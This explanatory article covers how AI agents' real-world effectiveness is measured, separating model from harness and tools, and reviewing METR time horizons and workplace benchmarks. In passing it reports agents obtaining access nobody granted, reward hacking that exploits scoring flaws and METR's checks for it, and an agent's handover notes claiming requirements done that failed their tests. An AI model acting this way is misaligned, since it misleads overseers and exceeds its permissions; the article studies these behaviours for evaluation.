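# Measuring what AI agents achieve in the real world, and how much of it is due to their tools

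## What operational effectiveness means and what makes up an agent

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each action based on the result of the last. Most new agents are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text. Companies use these agents to write software, search the web and handle customer requests. Their results are hard to interpret because they depend on the model, the software around it, the agent's tools and permissions, the computing power it may use and the people who help it. Researchers therefore study how much of a real task an agent completes and how much of that is due to the model itself.

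### One task, followed through the loop

A developer might ask a coding agent to find out why customers who reset their password can still log in with the old one, fix the bug, and get the fix accepted into the company's code. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* traces a similar request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent repeats the same loop for each step, and might read a few files, find out which tests currently fail, change the code and check it, fix a problem flagged by a style checker, and test again before handing over the result.

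A turn begins with the harness, the software that makes a model into an agent. Many papers call it a scaffold. It includes the prompts, action loop, memory handling, retries and stopping rules. The harness writes the text that the model receives, combining the developer's request, standing instructions, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The company's code reaches the model only as part of this text. The developer words the request, and a vague one can make the job fail.

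The next component is the model, the trained network alone, which turns input text or images into output. For example, it might output a request to open the file that handles passwords. The model chose that action, but the harness determined which actions were available. The harness then parses the output and, if the request is malformed, prompts the model again or stops.

A tool carries out the request. Tool access means the programs, accounts, data and permissions that let an agent act, and it varies greatly between installations. For example, an agent that may edit files but not run tests can't test its fix. The tool's results also depend on the environment, which here is the company's code, its tests and the machine they run on. If nobody wrote a test for password resets, a clean test run is weak evidence that the fix works, because of a gap in the environment rather than a failure of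 the model.

The result is then added to the text for the next turn. This makes long tasks difficult, because every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens (fragments of words) it can take in and put out in one call. As OpenAI explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the prompt lengthens as the conversation grows, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can exhaust the window. To stay within the limit, the harness summarises or drops older material, so a model that seems to have forgotten an instruction by the sixtieth step may not have received it in the latest prompt.

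The loop can end when the model returns a closing message instead of another tool request, when the harness stops the run after a set number of steps, or when the token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt) runs out. An agent that would have found the fault on its eightieth step fails if the limit is fifty steps.

The developer also wanted the fix accepted, so a colleague reads it and points out that customers who were already logged in stay logged in after a reset. The agent revises the fix, and the colleague approves it. The comment and the approval are both interventions, which are acts by a person during a run that change its outcome. Without the comment, the fix would have passed its tests but left a security hole.

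Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the loop down as a feedback system. At step $t$ the agent has a state $s_t$, which comprises its full context and any stored memory. The harness applies a function $c$ that selects what to show, and the model draws an action from a probability distribution conditioned on that selection alone:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t))$$

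The environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the harness combines $s_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$ into the next state. Zhang and colleagues infer that error recovery and coherence over long tasks are properties of the harness, not the model. That seems too strong, because although the harness controls whether an error message reaches the model, models differ in how well they use it. They allow for this when they discuss interaction, the extent to which a harness helps some models more than others. Their example is a harness that makes the agent check its own work, which should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one.

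Definitions of an agent differ. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent built on a language model as a model plus a harness, and divides the harness into six parts: what the model observes, how its context is managed, the control loop, the interface for actions (which includes tools), stored state, and verification. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but lists the choice of model among the harness's settings, which makes it impossible to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. The more useful convention keeps the two apart and treats an agent as a model together with its harness and tools, acting over many steps. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the Codex harness as independent of any particular model, so an experimenter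 can swap one and keep the other.

### Operational effectiveness

Operational effectiveness is how much of a real task an agent completes, to a usable standard, under the conditions of actual use. In the password example, the usable standard is a fix that the company's reviewers accept, and the conditions include the untidy code, the missing tests and the busy colleague.

Tests of agents approximate this with a stricter setup. In Anthropic's terms, a task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at the task, a grader is the logic that scores the attempt, and a transcript is the full record of the attempt. Its engineers run several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run. They also describe an agent that failed the evaluation as written even though it had found a better solution for the user. A grader can also pass work that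 should fail, such as the first version of the password fix.

The phrase "operational effectiveness" has its most settled meaning in US military testing. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for use by "typical military users". The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) defines operational effectiveness as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions in the environments it will meet. This definition judges a radio by what a platoon can do with it, so a radio that meets every technical specification is still ineffective if soldiers cannot work it under fire.

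Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, wrote the memorandum *Reporting of Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) Results* (2010) after noticing that the services' test agencies differed in how they evaluated and reported effectiveness. He separated measures of performance, which describe the system (such as its range or detection rate), from measures of effectiveness, which describe whether the mission succeeds, and he called it unacceptable to confuse them. He worried that testers might pass a system that meets its thresholds but fails with a typical crew, or fail one that misses a threshold but still gets more missions done. For a coding agent, the share of hidden tests it passes is a measure of performance, while the share of its fixes that reviewers accept and keep is much closer to a measure of effectiveness.

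That distinction applies almost unchanged to AI agents, as does the insistence on testing with ordinary users in realistic conditions. Two other safeguards would be worth borrowing. For major weapons programmes, the U.S. Code bars the contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test, except in roles they would also fill when the system is used in combat. For systems that contain AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent test dataset that shares no items with the training data and is kept from the developers by the testers. AI companies, by contrast, routinely publish scores for their own agents on public test sets.

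Other parts of the definition fit AI agents badly. Most office work has no enemy, so survivability and lethality do not apply. Armed forces keep lists of essential mission tasks, but nobody has such a list for "software work", so the result depends largely on who chooses the test tasks. Military testers examine a version representative of what troops will receive, with trained operators. A commercial agent may get a new model or harness within weeks, and its typical user could be a specialist or a beginner.

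The military definition also does not separate the contributions of a system's parts. Under the manual, testers must examine the AI model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it, but examining the model alone and its contribution to effectiveness is optional. This suits an army deciding whether to field a system, but it leaves largely unanswered how much of an agent's effectiveness is due to its tools. The manual excludes generative AI, the kind that language-model agents run on, until test procedures for it mature.

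### Capability, autonomy and usefulness

Effectiveness is easily confused with three related ideas, one of which is capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". An agent that could have fixed the password fault but lacked permission to open the file had the capability but achieved nothing. Separating the model's contribution from that of its tools requires a narrower notion of the model's own capability, which is the part of an agent's performance that is due to the model and would carry over to other harnesses and tools.

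The less direction an agent needs, the more autonomous it is. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles, from A.0, where the system acts only as its principal dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. At A.2 a person must stay engaged and be ready to take over, while at A.4 the agent works alone in certain circumstances. A more autonomous agent is not necessarily more effective. An agent that runs all night without help and produces an unusable fix is more autonomous, but less effective, than one that asks two questions and completes the task.

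Usefulness depends on what the finished task is worth. The password fix may be complete and accepted, but still have taken more of the reviewer's time than writing it from scratch would have. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) distinguishes capability from social value, arguing that a system may beat people in selected domains without proportional economic benefit. Effectiveness lies between capability and social value.

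### Affordances and three kinds of capability

What an agent achieves depends so much on its permissions that they need their own concept. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a 2023 paper from the London evaluation group Apollo Research, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues use "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to a system, such as internet access. They then define three sets of behaviour.

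- **Absolute capabilities** are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot whose files sit in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system that knows how to browse the web but has no connection lacks this one.
- **Reachable capabilities** add whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could obtain from where it stands. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can find a calculator.

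Suppose the agent in the password case may read the company's code but not change it. Its contextual capabilities then include describing the fix in a message, but not making it. If the agent can ask the developer for write access and get it, making the fix is a reachable capability. So is anything the agent could do with a password that someone left in a configuration file, and agents in real use have sometimes obtained access that nobody gave them. New permissions expand an agent's contextual and reachable capabilities but, on this account, not its absolute capabilities. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) applies the idea to email. A system may have the ability to correspond with people but cannot use it until someone connects the system to a mail server.

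The scheme is helpful for thinking about risk, but it does not separate what the model contributes from what its tools contribute. Absolute capability allows for any hypothetical tool, so it includes six-digit addition even though the model in the example cannot add. Own capability would exclude it. Sharkey and colleagues also classify the harness in two ways. They count scaffolding as part of the AI system where it alters what the system is capable of, but they also list it among the things that determine affordances, which by their definition leave absolute capabilities unchanged. Researchers who want to separate the model from the harness have to choose between these classifications. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) draws the line differently, treating an agent's components and design as affordances and executing code as a capability.

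Sharkey and colleagues add propensity, a system's tendency to show one behaviour rather than another. Their example is GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that usually refused to write harmful text, although users could trick it into doing so. Propensity also affects ordinary scores, because a model that tends to declare a task finished too early will score below its ability.

### Efficacy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define "efficacy" as an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal effect on it, which is different from effectiveness. Efficacy depends on how much impact the agent can have within its environment, from mere observation to near-complete control, and on how consequential that environment is. In a simulated environment, mistakes can usually be undone with a reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people, and in a physical one it handles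 tangible objects directly. A matrix combines impact and environment into levels from E.0 to E.5. An agent that can only observe is at E.0 in any environment. An agent with constrained impact in a simulated environment is at E.1, and each step up in impact (to intermediate, then comprehensive) or in environment (to mediated, then physical) adds one level, so comprehensive control of a physical environment is E.5.

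An agent with slight power over physical machinery thus ranks the same as one with substantial influence through human intermediaries. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix as a heuristic whose weights may need adjusting, and it also has a gap for software agents. If a colleague must approve the password fix, the agent's environment is mediated. But if the agent can change the live login system itself, it acts without a human intermediary and on no physical object, so none of the three kinds of environment fits.

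Efficacy measures how large an effect an agent could have, whether good or bad. An agent that wipes the customer database therefore shows high efficacy, even though it is not effective. Both measures depend on more than the underlying model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel state that the same model's profile "may vary hugely" with its environment and the tools added to it.

### Who needs which quantity

An agent might fix 60 of 100 bugs in a test with a plain harness, a small token budget and no human help. A company deciding whether to buy it wants to know how effective the whole system would be with the company's own code and reviewers. The company has no immediate reason to care whether the 60 fixes were due to the model or the harness, but it should consider that its staff will correct the agent along the way, which wasn't allowed in the test, and that its code may be messier than the test's.

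To predict what the next generation of models will be able to do, a forecaster needs to know the model's own capability. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. If next year's model scores 75 with a new harness, the harness is a confound because it changed along with the model, and the gain cannot be credited to either one alone. A locked-harness rule removes that confound by requiring every model to run in the same specified harness. Zhang and colleagues endorse such rules but point out that the resulting ranking holds only for that harness. The formal conditions for crediting a score to a model are stricter still.

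The 60 may be dangerously reassuring to a safety evaluator, who wants to know the most that the agent, or somebody determined to misuse it, could achieve. The evaluator must therefore put effort into elicitation, which means working on prompts, tools, harness or training to bring out the model's best performance. A low score after little elicitation is almost no evidence of what that best performance is.

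Published scores rarely specify which of these readers they are for. Zhang and colleagues observe that people treat the same score as a property of the model when they compare papers, of the benchmark when they track the field's progress, and of the agent when they decide what to deploy. They consider only the last reading well defined. Even then, the score describes the agent under the test's budget and permissions, which may be quite different from those a buyer grants.

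Many of the scores in this debate come from five test sets. In each, a program grades the result, so no person decides whether to accept it the way the colleague decided to accept the password fix.

- **SWE-bench Verified** consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, screened by human reviewers, which an agent must resolve by changing the code so that hidden tests pass.
- **SWE-bench Pro** applies the same idea to longer and harder changes, often across several files, in a wider range of projects that includes private commercial code.
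- **Terminal-Bench** sets tasks that an agent must complete by typing commands at a computer's terminal, such as building software or configuring a server.
- **GAIA** asks questions with short, checkable answers that take web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning to find.
- **CORE-Bench** gives an agent the code and data behind published scientific papers and requires it to rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results.

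## Benchmarks that compare agents with human working time

A score on SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench is the percentage of tasks an agent passes, so it depends on how hard the tasks are. It gives little idea of how large a job an agent can take on, and it stops being informative once agents pass nearly every task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to solve both problems by rating tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the resulting measure, the 50% time horizon.

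METR plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date, and the horizons have grown exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, and that the chart helped win support for slowing down AI development.

### Timing people and running agents

METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. An easy task, such as looking up a fact online, takes a few minutes. Training a classifier or tracking down a chain of bugs can take hours, and the longest tasks would take a person about 30 hours. A program can score the result of every task.

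About four people typically attempt each task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times:

$$T = (t_1 t_2 \cdots t_n)^{1/n}$$

If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is about 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110. The slowest time affects the geometric mean less because taking it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the times. This suits the rest of the analysis, which also uses logarithms. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of its 228 tasks, for example because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, it used an expert's figure.

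METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests agents. Staff first try a new model on a small development set, where they choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The candidate harnesses include research harnesses such as ReAct and Triframe, and the commercial Claude Code and Codex. METR has also compared the commercial two with its own harnesses in a separate experiment. Staff then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, for a total of about 1,000 runs, with limits on tokens and time and no human help.

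Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. To catch this "reward hacking", METR searches the runs for keywords, has language models look for suspicious runs, and flags others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. Staff also check whether the agent had enough tokens. The process takes at least a week or two.

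### The curve and a worked example

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of the agent's successes and failures. It assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the agent's probability of success on tasks that take people $t$ minutes, $\alpha$ sets the overall level, and $\beta$ is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each agent by logistic regression. Many tasks are variants of one another, so it gives less weight to tasks from large families. The horizon for a success rate $q$ is the point where the fitted curve crosses that rate:

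$$t_q = 2^{\left(\alpha - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

For the 50% horizon the inner logarithm is zero, which leaves $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a convenient historical example. METR originally put its 50% horizon at 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread that links to METR's report on the model. Odds of 80% to 20% are 4 to 1, so the log-odds fall by $\ln 4$ between the two points, and the slope is

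$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(137/25)} \approx \frac{1.386}{2.454} \approx 0.565$$

Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-0.565}$, or about 0.57. The same slope gives the success rate at any other length, such as one hour or eight:

$$\ln\frac{p(60)}{1-p(60)} \approx 0.565 \times \log_2\frac{137}{60} \approx 0.67, \qquad p(60) \approx 66\%$$

$$\ln\frac{p(480)}{1-p(480)} \approx -0.565 \times \log_2\frac{480}{137} \approx -1.02, \qquad p(480) \approx 26\%$$

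The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5 would complete two-thirds of the tasks that take people an hour and a quarter of those that take a full working day, which is 3.5 times its horizon.

These minutes measure the difficulty of the task, though people often misread them as the time an agent can work alone. METR leaves the agent's own working time out of the calculation. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

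Agents often succeed consistently on some tasks near their 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian measured the same pattern across 26 models. If the runs were independent and the fitted probabilities correct, all of a model's runs on a task should have had the same result about 60% of the time, but they did 83% of the time. Running an agent six times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of six tasks, and a 50% horizon depends partly on which tasks METR happened to include.

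The 80% horizon comes from the same two parameters, so it is not a separate measurement of reliability. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) acknowledged that progress on the hardest tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon. In the GPT-5 example, suppose a few more successes on very long tasks flattened the slope from 0.565 to 0.45 while the midpoint stayed at 137 minutes. The 80% horizon would drop from 25 minutes to 16, even though the agent had become no worse at short tasks.

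### What the comparison holds equal

METR generally gives people and agents the same instructions and affordances, and scores both with the same program. Neither knows the project beforehand. An agent therefore can't beat the people merely because it had a tool they lacked, and nobody can step in to help it partway through.

The result still measures an agent rather than a model, because the harness supplies some of the working habits that people bring themselves, such as keeping notes and checking a fix before handing it in. METR picks the harness to suit each model, which is closer to elicitation than to a locked-harness rule.

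In January 2026, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its in-house evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares five models on the same tasks under both, which gives some idea of how much the harness matters. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes under Vivaria to 78 under Inspect, and that of GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. The difference in task scores was statistically significant only for o3 and GPT-4o, and METR inferred that these two were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts. When METR repeated the comparison with three models on an enlarged set of tasks, the gap almost vanished (116 minutes against 119 for o3). The effect was modest in this case, but both setups were METR's own, so the result doesn't show how much a harness built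 for one particular model would add.

METR checks the token budget so that too low a limit doesn't determine the score. This also means that two agents with the same time horizon may cost very different amounts to run.

### How agents outgrew the tasks

METR also revised its tasks when it moved to Inspect. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

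GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% as a result, from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the new figures lay within the old confidence intervals (GPT-5's was 68 to 281 minutes), so this is roughly the instability that METR had warned of. But the revision also shortened the horizon's doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. According to METR, this is probably because the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

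Adding more long tasks to METR's suite kept it useful for only a few more months. In February 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide because the suite was nearly saturated, it had few long tasks, and the human times for them were often guesses. When an agent solves almost every task, its success rate would fall to 50% only at or beyond the length of the longest tasks in the suite, so a handful of tasks determines the estimate.

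Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a term in the fitting procedure that discourages extreme parameter values. METR (2026) reported in a note on its modelling assumptions that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

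By June, METR's hardest software tasks could no longer put an upper bound on the capabilities of Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) reached this conclusion after running the model on 38 of those tasks before its release. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on evidence that Anthropic supplied. Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. These failures were different from running out of ability on long tasks.

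### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements of public models' abilities that bear on AI research and development, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The task suite now includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, and the exponential trend continued on the longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours.

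A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year. The original chart, from March 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025, or a little more than a threefold increase per year. Press coverage gave the original chart's doubling time as four months, which makes the acceleration look slight, but that figure comes from METR's later estimates of roughly four months for models released since 2023. Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the change of tasks, as it did in January.

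Results were weaker on tasks whose answers no program could check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that it could use in its research, and its staff scored the designs. METR rated the best design, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, which is harsher than METR's wording. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

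The gap is probably due in part to how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check success immediately. Judging whether a model chose a good research direction takes much longer. METR had few tasks that test judgement, so the evidence is still limited, and METR gives no reliable rate of progress on them. The figure of a working week is also uncertain, because most human times in the new suite are estimates.

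### How well human time measures difficulty

A horizon in minutes is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are harder for agents too, and by a steady amount per doubling. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October 2026, tested this on METR's 228 tasks. They borrowed item-response theory, the statistics that exam boards use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together. Their simpler model replaces the straight line with a curve $f$ that the data determine and all agents share:

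$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The subscript $j$ marks the agent. If $f$ is a straight line, this becomes METR's equation with the same slope for every agent. METR had tried this version itself, and it predicted held-out results better than METR's published method on nearly every measure.

They found that $f$ is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for agents. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. To check that the curve's shape was not an artifact of fitting, they divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their models did better than the straight line on all 12 measures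 of accuracy.

Most of the improvement came from older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The 50% horizons of current agents are far above the flat stretch, where difficulty hardly changes with task length, but their 80% horizons may not be. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls inside that stretch. A small change in an agent's ability can move the 80% horizon a long way there, so this figure is less reliable than GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes.

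Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each agent's ability, $\alpha_j$, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities almost coincided with METR's published horizons. This is fairly good evidence for the chart as a record of progress, because it ranks and spaces agents much as a direct estimate of ability would, but it gives less support for taking the minutes literally. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they point out that nothing guarantees a straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours, the range that METR has since entered.

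The human times are also uncertain, but METR's calculation treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, included this uncertainty in the calculation, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error, such as contractors all being faster than typical professionals, would be a larger problem. If that error were as large as the usual spread between people, it would shift horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, putting GPT-5's anywhere from 60 to 315 minutes.

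METR bases its estimate of a task's length only on successful attempts. If two people finish a task in an hour and another gives up after four, METR records one hour, although the task would take a typical professional longer. Taking failed attempts into account raised time horizons by 28–47%.

Doubling times, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every variation. If all human times are too short by the same factor, correcting them moves every point up by the same distance on a logarithmic scale and leaves the slope unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data cannot rule this out. The 10% figure also applies only to a fixed set of tasks. METR's revision in January shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, so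 the choice of tasks seems to affect the trend more than errors in timing them.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the January data. The curves matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR's measurements therefore give a forecaster no more reason to extend the straight line than to use one of the other curves.

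### Tasks cleaner than real work

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a day of somebody's job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. It calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can check. In the original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks, and METR later found that their performance drops substantially when people grade the work as a whole.

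The contractors METR hires also see each project for the first time, so METR's task lengths reflect how long a new hire or freelancer would take. A developer who has maintained a company's login system for years might fix the password fault described earlier in 20 minutes. If a contractor needs two hours, METR would count it as a two-hour task. An agent with a two-hour horizon would have an even chance of fixing the fault, which would save the company 20 minutes of its own developer's time. METR studies separately how much agents speed up the people who work with them.

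A horizon in hours has a clear meaning only if the time people need for a task predicts whether a model will succeed, and outside software it may not. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the horizons differ greatly, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. But when METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time people needed did not predict a model's success well. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weak relationship across a broad range of paid work.

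OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on METR's original suite. According to Faisal, the writer Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave horizons 41 and 33 times as long. The shorter horizons on real tasks agree with METR's own warning, but the exact ratios deserve little weight. They compare a projected trend on one collection of tasks with observed results on another, and they use the 80% horizon, the less certain of METR's two figures.

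## Benchmarks built from real jobs

METR's tasks give an agent clear instructions and never require it to talk to anyone. In most jobs, part of the work is finding out what to do, and somebody else decides whether the result is good enough. Several groups have built tests with one or both of these features, and agents usually do much worse on them. In one case, the same runs scored 63% by one count and 8% by another. Low scores on these tests are hard to interpret because the model may be weak, or the agent may have lacked information, accounts or help that an employee would have had.

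### A software job with 26 colleagues

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 101 development assignments, each in a different real software project. The agent joins a simulated company, gets a short handoff note, and has to work out the requirements from workplace records and 26 simulated colleagues. Each colleague has particular responsibilities and only part of the information, and some of the evidence conflicts. SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, gives the agent a finished description of the problem.

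The assignments are large. According to a German trade report on the study, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the handoff note averages a little over 200 words, the key requirements are spread across six colleagues on average, and the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files. The agent has eight hours to ask questions, settle contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a handover note.

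Private tests then grade the code. The main ones are "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the old code and should pass once the change is correct. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment.

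The two columns are consistent because missing one requirement fails the whole assignment. If the 62.9% is an average over assignments, GPT-6 Astra passed about 60% of the tests in the 93 assignments it didn't complete, so its failed assignments contain a lot of working code. Stripe, a payments company, found a similar gap when it tested coding agents on payment integrations. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the average score in Stripe's test was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

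The all-or-nothing rule is stricter than normal practice in most workplaces. A reviewer would normally send an incomplete change back with comments for another try, as the colleague did with the password fix. The 8% is closer to the share of large assignments for which a company could accept GPT-6 Astra's work without review.

### Missing information or a weak model

Lei and colleagues tested whether the agents failed because they never learned what their coworkers wanted, by giving GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points for both, to almost 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither completed any more assignments.

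A simple calculation shows how odd this is. Suppose an assignment consisted of $n$ independent requirements and the agent met each one with probability 0.63. It would complete a share $0.63^n$ of its assignments, which matches the observed 8% when $n$ is about 5.5. Raising the probability to 0.79 should then have more than tripled the completion rate:

$$0.63^{5.5} \approx 0.08, \qquad 0.79^{5.5} \approx 0.27$$

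GPT-6 Astra completed 8 assignments with full instructions, the same number as without them. If its failures were independent of each other, it would have completed about 27. Most of the unfinished assignments therefore probably contain at least one thing that the agent gets wrong even with full instructions. Missing information accounts for perhaps 16 of the 37 points that GPT-6 Astra lost on the tests, but for almost none of its unfinished assignments.

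Lei et al. examined the runs of Claude Opus 5.5 in detail and found that it sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Cornelißen reports that one reason is that Opus never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. Of the failed tests that could be traced to a requirement, 56% concerned one that Opus knew about but did not implement correctly. Of the 826 requirements that Opus reported as done in its handover notes, 255 failed their tests.

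Opus's failure to chase answers seems to come from poor working habits rather than a lack of access. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an extreme case. It could message all 26 colleagues but on average sent no messages, so it learned less than 2% of what they knew. The harness, the software around the model, may also be partly at fault. It could keep a list of unanswered questions and show it to the model every hour, or block the handover note until each requirement had a passing test. If these changes raised the completion rate, some of the failures to follow up or check work would be due to missing features in the harness.

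The detailed figures are also less reliable than the headline ones. They cover only Opus, and its behaviour was classified by another language model, GPT-6 Astra. Lei and colleagues call the links they found between behaviour and results exploratory.

### How much depends on the simulated office

Agents can score in double digits even on benchmarks with simulated colleagues and a strict rule for success. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes 56 simulated companies in which an agent works a nine-hour day with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent has routine duties, new events that arrive during the day, and a cross-department project with steps that only colleagues can carry out. It solves the day only if it completes every required responsibility and does nothing prohibited.

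Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of these simulated workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. The best agents can evidently coordinate with simulated colleagues for a full day, so coordination alone is less likely to explain the low completion rate in SWE-CoWork, where the agent must also write thousands of lines of correct code. This comparison is loose, because the leading models and the tasks were different. But the wide spread in Wong's results suggests that the model matters a lot, since every agent faced the same companies.

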